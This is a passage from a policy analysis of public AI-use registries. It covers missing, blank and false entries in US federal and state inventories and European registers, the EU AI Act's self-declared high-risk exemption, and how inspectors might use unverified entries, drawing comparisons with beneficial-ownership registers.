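Neither growth rate measures how much more AI the government is using. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 in one year, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase that Brookings measured. Yet its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that there had been no major change in how much AI the agency used. NASA had started to include research and development projects that it previously left out, partly because the reporting requirements had changed. Most of its 425 uses could therefore have been missing from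 the 2024 inventory without anyone outside the agency noticing.

The law also exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from reporting. Other agencies don't have to list ordinary commercial software with AI features individually, unless they use it for something high-impact, a category that carries extra duties. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls individual reporting of such software "impracticable" and instead has agencies certify on a form that they use it. That seems reasonable for a spellchecker, but it relies on the agency's own staff to decide which uses are not high-impact.

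State rules also have gaps. California's law exempts the courts and the University of California, although courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties have begun testing an AI tool that drafts orders and research memos, as Stocktonia (2026) reports. New York's criminal justice agency pays for local police technology, including AI-powered licence plate readers, but has no entry. Its spokesman said ITS had determined that the agency itself used nothing that met the state's definition of AI. He also said the agency does not track how its grant recipients use AI.

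Some agencies show where they have left something out. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party tally, counts 24 entries in the federal file whose details the agency withheld, 15 of them from NASA. Readers can count these entries without knowing what the systems do. The tally shows no such entries for the Justice Department, but the department describes its inventory as incomplete because of legal and policy restrictions on sharing information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. Readers therefore know that Justice Department systems are missing, but not how many.

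The closest thing to a measurement of completeness comes from a freedom of information lawsuit. Three advocacy groups, Just Futures Law, Pangea Legal Services and Mijente, obtained records from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Lawfare reports from these records that ICE was running roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public DHS inventory listed 23. If the two counts use the same definition of a tool, the public list omitted about 45% of them. DHS may have had lawful grounds for leaving some out, and others may have been too new for an annual list. *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, published by Just Security, reports that the next inventory listed 158 active uses across the department, compared with 67 entries in 2023.

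### Blank safeguards

As more agencies have filed, the main weakness of the federal inventory has shifted from missing entries to empty ones, as may also have happened with the Register of Overseas Entities. Agencies label 445 of the 3,611 uses high-impact, and OMB requires them to report on safeguards for each one, such as testing before deployment, monitoring, and a way for people to appeal.

AI Analytics rebuilt its tally from OMB's machine-readable file, and its totals match GovExec's and Brookings's. The table shows AI Analytics's counts for five of the eight safeguards.

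| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Human failsafe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

For each safeguard, the field is blank for about 71% of the high-impact uses. The share is almost identical across safeguards, which suggests that agencies tended to answer either all of the questions or none. Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked at least some of the required information.

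An agency may well have tested a system without recording it here, so AI Analytics marks blank fields as "not stated". But AI Analytics wrongly says that seven in ten *agencies* have said nothing, when the table counts systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs alone reports 215 of the 445 systems, so the national figure could change a lot if that department wrote less. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the department had given more detail about its risk management in 2024 than in 2025.

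The count of 445 excludes another 110 uses labelled "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact". AI Analytics warns that anyone who searches the file for "high-impact" will count these too, and get 555.

Blank fields are common in Europe as well. In *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) assessed two German platforms against a checklist drawn from a proposal for a national AI register. Using only public information, they marked each item as present, partly present, absent or impossible to judge from outside. One platform, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), lists AI in public administration. Its fields for data protection impact assessments were blank for every system the researchers analysed, with no explanation.

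This is partly due to the platforms' purposes. The marketplace exists mainly to help public bodies find and reuse each other's systems, and the other platform, Plattform Lernende Systeme, showcases German AI research and business. An official who wants to share a useful tool has little reason to summarise its impact assessment. Peljto and colleagues are judging both platforms by a standard that neither was built to meet, although Germany has no federal register designed for that purpose.

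### Voluntary registers and uncontroversial systems

Filing on the German marketplace is voluntary. In May 2026 it listed 115 active systems and 205 more that were planned, in development or being phased out. Peljto and colleagues found no entries from the Federal Criminal Police or the federal police, and contrast this with credible reports that law enforcement uses AI. But the report they cite is about the police of one German state, so it is plausible but not proven that the two federal agencies use AI they have not listed.

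Peljto and colleagues review a study by Nieuwenhuizen, which found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. The first figure is an unusually clear measure of missing filers, because anyone can get a complete list of municipalities. It is a less exact measure of missing systems, since a small municipality might have nothing to report.

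Which systems are missing may matter more than how many, because a half-complete register is much less useful to a regulator if the omissions are concentrated among the systems most likely to hurt someone. Cath and Jansen, in another study reviewed by Peljto and colleagues, found that the early registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki covered mostly uncontentious administrative uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. However, Scassa notes that the Dutch national register, which opened two years after Amsterdam's, has 13 entries related to policing, including facial recognition and predictive models.

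Nieuwenhuizen also found a benefit that does not depend on anyone reading the register. Filling in an entry made officials think about whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. This is a good reason to have a register, but it does not help an inspector find systems whose owners never registered them.

The UK created its standard for recording algorithms in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024. A legal duty should produce more entries than a voluntary standard does, though California's first inventory was also required by law and had no entries.

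### Wrong and out-of-date entries

False entries have received much less attention than missing ones, because checking an entry takes more work than noticing that one is missing. GAO checked the two uses of AI for cybersecurity that DHS had listed and found that one was not AI. DHS did not verify whether the systems on its list were correctly described as AI. Two entries are too few to estimate an error rate.

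The German platforms show how errors can get into a registry. On Plattform Lernende Systeme, Peljto and colleagues found that the form for new entries accepts any text in any field. On the marketplace, the field for "AI method" mixes techniques with areas of application, so two people describing the same system could fill it in differently. According to the proposal behind their checklist, the same application sometimes appears on several German platforms under different names or with conflicting descriptions. When descriptions conflict, at least one must be wrong or incomplete, and anyone can discover this by comparing the entries.

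Readers also struggle to tell whether an entry is current. Some federal agencies do not give their AI uses permanent ID numbers, so a renamed entry looks like one system was retired and another started. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, and could link only a little over 1,000 uses between 2024 and 2025. AI Analytics' tally counts 3,273 entries as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired, which leaves 338 with no clear indication of whether anyone is using the system.

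Annual updates also leave inventories out of date. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring their high-impact uses into line with the required safeguards or stop using them. DHS did not post an inventory reflecting those safeguards until months after the deadline, FedScoop reports. Until then, anyone checking whether DHS had complied would have been reading the old version. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE still fell short of even the Trump administration's minimal standards. The delay can also make agencies look worse than they are. Several added details to their own inventories around the April deadline, and the merged file may not include all of them, so some of the blanks in the table may since have been filled.

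### Confusion, reluctance and concealment

An agency might leave a system out of a registry because of confusion, reluctance or concealment. A confused agency doesn't realise that the rules cover the system. A reluctant agency knows that the rules could cover it but chooses the reading or exemption that keeps it off the list. An agency engaged in concealment knows that it must report the system and hides it. Better guidance will fix confusion but will do nothing about concealment.

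There is strong evidence that agencies are confused about what to report, and the best of it comes from agencies that reported too much. One California agency told the legislature that its cybersecurity software makes high-stakes decisions about people, though it had nothing to gain by saying so. NASA's missing research projects are also consistent with confusion, since the federal rules have long been unclear about research. In New York, auditors found the problem before the first inventory existed. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told New York Focus that agencies could reasonably disagree about whether a tool that ranks permit applications "directly" affects the public. Confusion persists even where the rules are more detailed. The inspector general of the Small Business Administration called for better classification of high-impact uses in September 2026, according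 to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

Confusion is a weaker explanation for California's corrections department. The law explicitly mentions criminal justice and covers systems that produce scores, and COMPAS scores prisoners. Officials may have thought that a tool for assigning people to rehabilitation programmes did not count. Concealment also seems unlikely, because published regulations require the department to use COMPAS.

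Agencies' reluctance to disclose their use of AI is easiest to see when someone asks them directly. In 2025 California's employment department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used its fraud-scoring algorithm, saying that the answer could help criminals. A year later it described the system in the public inventory, including the data it uses and how claimants can appeal. Either the risk had gone away or it was never large enough to justify refusing to answer. California's technology department also declined to release a separate list of high-risk generative AI, calling publication an unnecessary security risk.

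The federal evidence on reluctance is mixed. Some agencies removed the high-impact label from uses around the April deadline, when the label was about to bring burdensome safeguards. But of the 207 uses that Brookings could match from the equivalent category in 2024, 175 were labelled high-impact in 2025. The definition had narrowed, so some of the 32 downgrades were probably correct. If agencies were relabelling systems wholesale to avoid the safeguards, there should have been more downgrades.

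The ICE records are the most likely case of concealment. The agency's internal records listed 42 tools, so it can't claim it was unaware of the 19 missing from the public list. But officials may not have known that the rules required them to disclose those tools. To show concealment, someone would have to check each of the 19 and find tools that had no exemption and that officials deliberately left out.

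Most of the documented gaps look like the result of confusion and a lack of follow-up, with some reluctance to disclose policing and fraud detection systems. But this evidence is seriously biased towards careless agencies. Reporters found New York's missing systems in contract records and press releases, and California's in regulations and old news stories. An agency that wanted to hide a system would try not to leave such traces, so concealment could be considerably more common than the documented gaps suggest.

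### Private developers

Nearly everyone who filed these entries works for a public body, so the entries are a limited guide to registries that private companies will have to fill in, like the EU's database of high-risk systems. That database was not yet operating when Peljto and colleagues looked for it in February 2026.

Outsiders can trace what a government agency does because it publishes contracts, answers to legislators and auditors, and has to respond to freedom of information requests. The employer in Lyon that ranks job applicants by software has few such obligations, so if its provider never registers, a reporter may have no other record to check. Companies also have different motives from agencies. A provider might keep a system off a registry to avoid the cost of compliance or to hide its methods from competitors, but it might register eagerly if customers refuse to buy unregistered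 software. It is unclear which motive would be stronger.

Plattform Lernende Systeme lists 1,305 projects and includes companies. But people list a project there because they want others to see it, so the listings show little about what they would do with a system they would rather not discuss.

Public estimates of how many filings are missing or false are hard to find even in China, which requires companies to file certain algorithms and generative AI services with the authorities. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how prepared 24 countries are to govern advanced AI, and found most of them weaker at verification and compliance than at setting up institutions. That matches the pattern in American and European inventories, where governments have found it easier to create a registry than to check it. The best evidence on how private filers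 behave when nobody checks still comes from the ownership registers, where millions of companies have been filing for years.

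## When a provider declares its own system outside the rules

The EU AI Act makes providers classify their own systems, so the firm that wrote the applicant-ranking software used in Lyon decides whether the Act's strict rules cover it. Nobody has to approve the classification of hiring software before it goes on sale. If the provider concludes that its system is not high-risk, the Act's duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight do not apply. Its customers are also exempt from their own high-risk duties, and the registry entry needs only a few lines. A mistake in this declaration therefore matters more than a mistake anywhere else in the entry.

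### How a listed use becomes high-risk

Under Article 6 of the Act, a system is high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, or if the provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The second condition is the one that matters for the registry. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including hiring, essential services, policing and migration.

Whether a system counts as high-risk then depends on what the provider intends it for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base this on the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation taken together. If the brochure promotes the system to recruiters, a clause in the terms of service that rules out hiring doesn't keep it off the high-risk list. Having a person make the final decision doesn't either, since the Act requires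 human oversight of high-risk systems.

The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026 but came out in May (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

### The exemption

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system even though its use is on the list. The system has to meet one of four conditions, which the European Commission illustrates with examples:

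- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews or confirming with a bar association that an applicant is a member.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in it.
- It detects patterns in past decisions and does not replace or influence them without proper human review. An audit of old, anonymised hiring data could qualify.
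- It performs a preparatory task before the real assessment begins, such as converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories.

A system needs to meet only one condition to be exempt, with no further test of whether it is dangerous. But the Commission says that providers should read the conditions narrowly and that an exempt system must not materially influence the decision. A provider can't split a ranking tool into harmless-looking modules and exempt each one, because the Commission assesses the combined system.

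The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely performance at work. Merely sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

Before selling an exempt system, the provider must write down its intended purpose, why its use is on the list, which condition for exemption the system meets and why, and why it does not profile anyone. The provider keeps this assessment and hands it over if an authority asks. It must also register the system under Article 49(2).

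A provider can avoid both documenting an exemption and registering its product by concluding that the product has no listed use. The Commission's examples show how fine the distinction can be. A tool that schedules interviews has a listed use but is exempt, so it needs an entry, while a tool that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording is outside the list and needs none. Software that organises CVs in a searchable database is exempt, but software that only displays an applicant's unaltered employment history may be outside the list. A provider that wants to avoid attention would prefer its product to be off the list rather than exempt, so only providers that accept that their product has a listed use will register exempt systems.

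### The dispute over registering exempt systems

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to abolish registration for exempt systems. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) called registration a disproportionate burden, because these systems pose no significant risk if the exemption applies. Providers would still have to write the assessment, and authorities could still ask to see it.

The savings from the change to registration were probably small. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, gives the Commission's estimates for three other changes in the package. Relaxing the duty to train staff in AI would save €222.75 million a year, delaying the high-risk rules would save €68 million to €204 million, and extending small-company concessions to somewhat larger companies would save €2.5 million. The Commission estimated that the whole package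 would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. That leaves about €4 million, at either end of the range, for all the remaining changes, including the one to registration. So unless some other change was expected to add costs, ending the registration of exempt systems accounted for at most a little over 1% of the savings the Commission expected.

The telecoms trade associations Connect Europe and GSMA supported the deletion. The EU's data protection authorities, the consumer organisation BEUC and a committee representing European doctors opposed it. In February 2026 civil society groups, trade unions and others wrote to lawmakers asking them to restore the duty. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, supported most of the package but objected to keeping a provider's classification entirely internal. It wanted providers to register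 the classification or notify national authorities where necessary.

The committee's objection shows a weakness in the Commission's case, because an authority can ask for an assessment only if it knows that the system exists. Without registration, the authority would have to learn of the system from a complaint, a news story or an advertisement, which is how outsiders found most of the systems missing from American inventories.

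The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each restored the registration requirement. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) correctly predicted in April that it would survive their negotiations. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, describes registering exempt systems as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but it shortened the form as a concession to the Commission's concern about costs.

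### What the shorter form asks for

Annex VIII of the Act lists the contents of each type of entry. The July amendment deleted two items from the list for exempt systems.

| Information | High-risk system | Exempt system, original Act | Exempt system, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and contact details of the provider, anyone filing for it and its EU representative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
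| Trade name and any other reference that identifies the system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Status, such as on the market or recalled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which Article 6(3) condition applies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Short summary of why the system is not high-risk | No | Yes | No |
| EU countries where it is available | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data the system uses and how it works | Yes | No | No |
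| Declaration of conformity and, for most uses, instructions | Yes | No | No |

Dropping the summary of reasons from the form can't have saved the provider much work, because the provider already had to write it for its own assessment. The summary would have been as unverified as the rest of the entry, but readers could have recognised a bad reason and asked about it. They have very little to question when the entry gives only the name of a condition.

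Removing the list of countries makes the registry less useful for finding systems. A French inspector can no longer tell from the form which exempt hiring tools are on sale in France, and would have to contact providers of such tools across the EU.

### What the database leaves out by design

Even if every provider files honestly, the public database will not show who uses most of the systems in it. Deployers have to register only if they are public bodies, so the employer in Lyon files nothing. An employer does have to register if it is also a provider. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, a company that builds a system for its own use is a provider. An employer can also become a provider by using a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, because that changes the system's purpose to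 a high-risk one. Many employers in this position probably won't realise that they have to register anything.

*AICat* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2025) identifies other gaps in the registration rules. An entry does not have to name the AI model inside the system, so nobody could use the database to find every hiring tool built on a model that turns out to be faulty. High-risk systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, go on national registers instead of the public EU database. The rule for exempt systems has no such exception, so a provider that declares its electricity software exempt must enter it in the EU database, while one that accepts the high-risk label registers it nationally.

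Systems for policing, migration and border control go in a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Article 49 of the EU AI Act also requires less information in these entries. An entry for an exempt system omits the condition that the provider relies on for the exemption. If a police supplier declares its software exempt, officials who can read the entry still can't see the reason there and would have to ask for the assessment.

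Systems already on the market are another large gap. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems that went on sale before the high-risk rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but those meant for private customers have no such deadline. According to the amending regulation, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit can go on selling the same type and model. If the software in Lyon dates from 2025 and its design never changes significantly, its provider could sell it for years without an entry. By contrast, the UK's Register of Overseas Entities covered land purchases dating back to 1999.

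### When registration starts

The July amendment postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 49 is in Section 5, so, going by the text, it has applied since the original date of 2 August 2026.

However, Article 6 is in Section 1, so the rules that make a system high-risk or exempt don't apply until December 2027. A provider that registered today would be relying on a classification that has no legal effect yet.

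For high-risk systems, Article 111 largely removes the problem. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in October 2026 is on the market before the high-risk rules start, so it doesn't need an entry unless its design changes significantly after that. But Article 111 mentions only high-risk systems, so on a literal reading the provider of a new interview scheduler has had to register since August, while the provider of a new CV-ranking tool can wait until December 2027 or longer. It is very unlikely that anyone intended this difference.

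The most sensible reading is that Article 49 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 but has almost nothing to apply to until 2 December 2027. A cautious provider of an exempt system might still register early, since registration requires little information.

### The likeness to "no beneficial owner"

An exempt entry resembles a company's statement that it has no beneficial owner. Both can be true and lawful, and they are easy to make. An overseas entity that reports no owner avoids verification, and a provider that reports an exemption avoids most of the Act.

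The provider of a genuine CV database and a provider that understates what its ranking tool does can submit the same form, so readers can't judge either provider's statement from the entry alone.

One advantage of the EU's version is that the provider of an exempt system must have a written assessment ready, so an inspector who doubts the entry knows what document to ask for.

In other ways, the AI declaration is more open to abuse. A company has little reason to deny having an owner unless somebody wants to stay hidden, but any provider can save money by avoiding the high-risk rules. The legal test is also vaguer. Simple arithmetic usually shows whether someone holds more than 25% of a company's shares, but deciding whether software "materially" influences a decision takes judgement, so two honest providers could classify near-identical products differently.

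### A CV-ranking tool described as a "preparatory task"

Suppose the provider of the Lyon software registers it as exempt, gives its intended purpose as "organising applications to help recruiters prepare their review", and selects the condition for preparatory tasks.

The Commission's draft gives an exempt example that fits this description well, in which software organises CV information into a database that recruiters can search. The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the letter assigned to the condition for preparatory tasks, so even the Commission seems to have confused the two. The draft also gives a high-risk example that fits almost as well, in which recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and the software produces a shortlist of matching profiles. Both products let a recruiter search a collection of CVs.

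The order of the results could determine whether a system falls outside the rules. If 400 people apply for a warehouse job and the recruiter searches for those with a forklift licence, the software might find 90. If it lists them by date of application, it has only sorted them, and the recruiter still has to judge who is suitable. If it puts the "best matches" at the top and the recruiter stops reading after 30, the applicant in 80th place has lost her chance because of the software, even though nobody rejected her.

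The second version is high-risk under the draft, which treats scoring and ranking as evaluation even if a recruiter can override the result. It probably also counts as profiling, because the software uses personal data to assess how well each person suits the job. If so, it would be high-risk even if ranking could count as preparation.

An inspector could start with the sales materials and the manual to find out which version the provider is selling, since the legal test is what the provider intends. The phrase "your top five candidates" in a brochure would nearly settle the question. The technical documentation should show whether the software calculates a score for each applicant, even if recruiters never see it.

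If the documents are vague, the inspector could submit the same batch of CVs twice, changing only one applicant's work experience. If that applicant moves up or down the list, the system is ranking her on the content of her CV. Even if she stays in place, the system might be ranking on something else, so the inspector would need to vary other details before accepting that the list is neutral.

Usage records would show how often recruiters open applications near the bottom. They are weaker evidence about the classification, because an employer may be using the tool in a way the provider ruled out. In that case the employer may have become the provider of a high-risk system.

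The public entry contains none of this evidence. It gives the provider's one-line description, which fits both versions of the product.

### How authorities can reopen a classification

Article 80 lets national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, overrule a provider. If an authority has sufficient reason to believe that a system the provider declared exempt is high-risk, it must evaluate the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If the provider was wrong, the authority orders the provider to bring the system into line with the high-risk rules by a set date. The authority must also tell the Commission and other EU countries if the system is in use outside its own country. It can fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules. A provider that made an honest mistake faces a fine only if it fails to correct the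 problem in time.

Which authority acts depends on who built the system. In the Lyon example, one firm wrote the software and another trained the model, so a French authority would normally handle the case. If one company had made both, the Commission's AI Office alone would handle it. A French authority with well-founded suspicions could then ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office would have four months to say whether it will use its powers.

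These are substantial powers, but an authority needs a reason to begin an evaluation, and the shortened entry rarely provides one. The authority can instead ask for the provider's written assessment, which the provider must be able to produce at any time. Such requests would take little effort, and the response to Companies House's letters in 2018 suggests they could work.

Employers that buy these systems could also report false exemption claims, but they have little reason to. The Commission encourages them to check in the database whether a product they are buying is exempt, and they could easily notice a false claim because they have both the sales pitch and the product. However, the exemption also frees them from their own duties under the high-risk rules.

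A rejected applicant has a better motive to complain, and can do so to the authority. But she can't look up the employer in the registry, because private employers don't register. The Act requires employers to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system, but not when the software is exempt, so she may never learn which product to complain about.

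## What an unverified public entry can and cannot support

An authority deciding which hiring tools to inspect may have little to go on except what the providers wrote about their own products. There is a simple argument that it shouldn't rely on those entries:

1. Regulators use the registry to choose whom to inspect.
2. Providers with the most to hide gain the most from declaring their systems low-risk.
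3. False entries therefore gather where the risk is highest.
4. Inspectors who follow the registry will stay away from the systems they most need to see.

"Low-risk" here covers any entry that puts a system outside the strict rules, such as an exemption claim under the EU AI Act. The argument is a better reason to be cautious about the registry than to ignore it.

### Inspectors who work from self-reported data

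It is too early to know how European authorities will use the AI database, but American workplace inspectors already choose many of their visits using data that employers report about themselves. Employers send the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, a yearly summary of injuries and illnesses. OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) describes how the agency uses these summaries to list workplaces with high or rising rates for inspection.

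An employer could stay off those lists by leaving injuries out of its report or by not reporting. To try to prevent both, OSHA adds a random sample of workplaces with low rates, to "verify the reliability" of the data, and a random sample of employers that didn't report, so that they can't count on avoiding a visit.

Inspectors carried out 652 inspections under the programme between April 2023 and December 2024. They found more violations per visit than in OSHA's other planned inspections outside construction, although serious violations were about equally common in both. So self-reported data can point inspectors towards real problems. But these results cover only the places that inspectors visited, and provide little evidence about employers whose reports kept them off the lists.

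In the programme's early years, many employers did not report at all. GAO estimated that OSHA received summaries for 35% of the workplaces that owed one in 2016, and 46% in 2018. In 2019 OSHA identified nearly 220,000 employers that might have failed to report, and mailed reminder postcards to about 27,000 of them. According to GAO, it cited 255 employers for not reporting between December 2017 and September 2019, so an employer that wanted to avoid attention could stay silent with little risk of being cited.

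### Who has a reason to misdeclare

It is plausible that the worst providers misdeclare the most, but nobody has measured this for AI systems. A provider whose software would fail an inspection has more to gain from avoiding the strict rules, because it also avoids the cost of fixing the software. It may also have more to lose, because lawyers and reporters will look up what it declared if its software turns out to reject older applicants.

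Many false entries are made without any intent to hide the most dangerous systems. Most of the documented gaps in government inventories look like confusion. Ownership registers offer some support for the view that false entries are deliberate, such as the Leeds business centre where almost every company claimed to have no owner.

However, the argument holds even if providers are merely careless. Only a high-risk system can be falsely declared low-risk, so every such error involves a system that the strict rules should cover. Deliberate evasion makes the problem worse by concentrating false declarations among the most harmful of those systems.

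Providers also have much more reason to misdeclare once inspectors start using the entries, because an answer can then trigger an inspection. Error rates from the registry's early years could therefore understate later ones.

### A registry of 1,000 systems

Suppose a registry lists 1,000 systems, of which 100 are actually high-risk. Providers declare 70 of those as high-risk and the other 30 as low-risk. For simplicity, suppose also that providers declare every low-risk system correctly.

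| | Really high-risk | Really low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared high-risk | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Declared low-risk | 30 | 900 | 930 |

Before reading a system's entry, an inspector should assume a 10% chance that the system is high-risk. If the entry lists it as low-risk, the chance falls to 30 in 930, or 3.2%. The unverified entry therefore cuts the chance by about two-thirds, even though some entries are false.

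An inspector looking for high-risk systems would be mistaken to ignore the registry. If she has time for 50 visits and chooses at random from the whole registry, she can expect to find five. If she visits only systems declared high-risk, all 50 will be high-risk, compared with an expected one or two among 50 declared low-risk.

But 30% of the high-risk systems are declared as low-risk, and they may be the worst ones. Suppose that 7 of the 70 honestly declared systems have a serious defect, compared with 15 of the 30 misdeclared ones. Then 15 of the 22 defective systems, about two-thirds, are among the entries she never opens. She will still seem to be looking in the right place, because visits to the declared high-risk systems will find a defect 10% of the time, while visits to the "low-risk" systems would find one only 1.6% of the time.

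OSHA's record can't settle the question, because a regulator can have a good success rate per visit and still miss most of what it is looking for.

The entry becomes less useful as more providers lie. If 90 of the 100 high-risk systems were labelled low-risk, a system with that label would have a 9.1% chance of being high-risk, and the inspector would learn almost nothing from reading the entry. She can't tell from the registry how many high-risk systems are mislabelled. If 70 systems are declared high-risk, there could be no hidden ones, or 30, or 200.

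### The case for publishing unchecked entries

If checking is expensive, a government may have to choose between publishing unchecked entries and publishing nothing. There is a good case for publishing.

A false entry can be evidence. Before it registers, the firm that wrote the Lyon software may never have told an authority what the software does. Once it claims the exemption for preparatory tasks, it has made a dated statement under its own name. A former employee who knows that the software scores applicants can point to a specific falsehood, and a prosecutor can compare the entry with the sales brochure. The firm can still lie, but people who would readily stay quiet may hesitate to lie on the record.

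Publication also lets outsiders check entries without the registrar paying them. By November 2016, seven months after UK companies had to start recording their owners, a group of outside organisations had analysed the new register. Global Witness and Open Ownership's *Learning the lessons from the UK's public beneficial ownership register* (2017) reports that the group found 2,160 owners with a birth year of 2016, others with birth years as late as 9988, and more than 500 spellings of "British". Companies House then changed its online form to flag unlikely ages and reject impossible ones, and planned to replace the free-text box for nationality with a list.

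Critics often cite such errors as a reason not to bother with public registers. Global Witness replies that people know about the UK register's weaknesses only because its data is open. This is a strong point, because a closed register with the same mistakes would have looked better, and its operators would have had less reason to fix them.

True entries can matter even more than exposed errors. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) describes how its Czech sister organisation used neighbouring Slovakia's public register in 2018 to discover that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a major agriculture company. The discovery was possible because the information was correct and a Czech researcher could read it.

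Publication might also discourage misuse before anyone investigates. In 2020, the year after Luxembourg set up its public register, more companies deregistered there than registered, for the first time in the country's history. Transparency International EU links this to the secrecy of Luxembourg's financial sector. That may be right, but the pandemic also began that year, so the register is not the only possible cause.

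### What outsiders need

Anyone who reads the register can tell that an owner born in 9988 is a mistake, but plausible errors are harder to detect. When Global Witness reported that 2,083 company owners were disqualified directors, it relied on information about who had been banned as well as the list of owners. Likewise, nobody could tell from the Lyon provider's entry alone whether its software ranks applicants.

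Volunteers also choose which entries to check by what interests them. A false entry makes a better news story if it belongs to a minister than to a warehouse operator, even if the warehouse's software affects more people. Public scrutiny is therefore a poor way to learn how common errors are, and many providers could reasonably expect nobody will ever look at their entry.

Finally, somebody with legal powers has to act on what outsiders find. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, give the example of the US database where sponsors of clinical trials must publish their results. Anyone could see which sponsors were late, but almost 55% of the trials in one sample had still broken the reporting rules. Late sponsors could face penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing them.

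### The 2022 ruling and the right to look

The public can scrutinize entries only if the law lets people see them. In the EU, company ownership entries have become much harder for the public to see since November 2022.

*WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022) began when the operator of Luxembourg's register refused to hide the details of two beneficial owners from the public. One was WM, who owned a real estate company, and the other owned a company called Sovim. WM and Sovim went to court, and the Luxembourg judges asked the EU's highest court whether the rule behind public access was valid. That court's judgment records that EU lawmakers had opened the registers in 2018 partly because they wanted "greater scrutiny of information by civil society".

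In *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-37/20 and C-601/20* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that public access could help to prevent money laundering, and that this aim could justify even a serious intrusion on privacy. But it found the intrusion neither strictly necessary nor proportionate. An unlimited number of people could learn about an owner's finances, then keep the information and pass it on. The older EU rule had given access only to people with a "legitimate interest", and the court didn't think that opening the registers to everyone had brought enough extra benefit. The European Commission had pointed out that legitimate interest is hard to define, but the court said this didn't justify giving everyone access.

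The older rule was less intrusive, but it didn't work well. According to Open Ownership's *Striking a balance*, investigative journalists and campaign groups often could not get the data or could not use it effectively. Transparency International's *Legitimate interest 2.0* describes a German tax justice group that asked in 2018 about companies it suspected of tax avoidance and money laundering. The authorities found the group's two-page explanation insufficient in one case and asked for a journalist's ID in another.

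The 2022 judgment recognised that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest. Even so, at least eight countries immediately suspended public access for everyone, including journalists, according to Transparency International EU. When Transparency International tested the replacement systems in 14 countries in 2025, Ireland and Hungary refused its requests. Irish officials wanted it to show that the company had links to a convicted person or assets in a high-risk country, which is often what an investigator is trying to find out. Germany had not answered after six months. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* reports that no country supplied past owners, so a researcher could not have found out who owned a company when it bought a building.

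New EU rules should fix some of this. They presume that journalists, campaigners and academics who work on money laundering have a legitimate interest, and they set time limits for decisions. Countries had until 10 July 2026 to adopt them. In September the Commission sent formal notices to 18 of the 27 member states for missing the deadline or failing to report their changes. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*, found that only Austria had since brought new access rules into force, and found no new step in eleven of the 18. Some of these countries, including France, already offer access that may fall short of the new rules.

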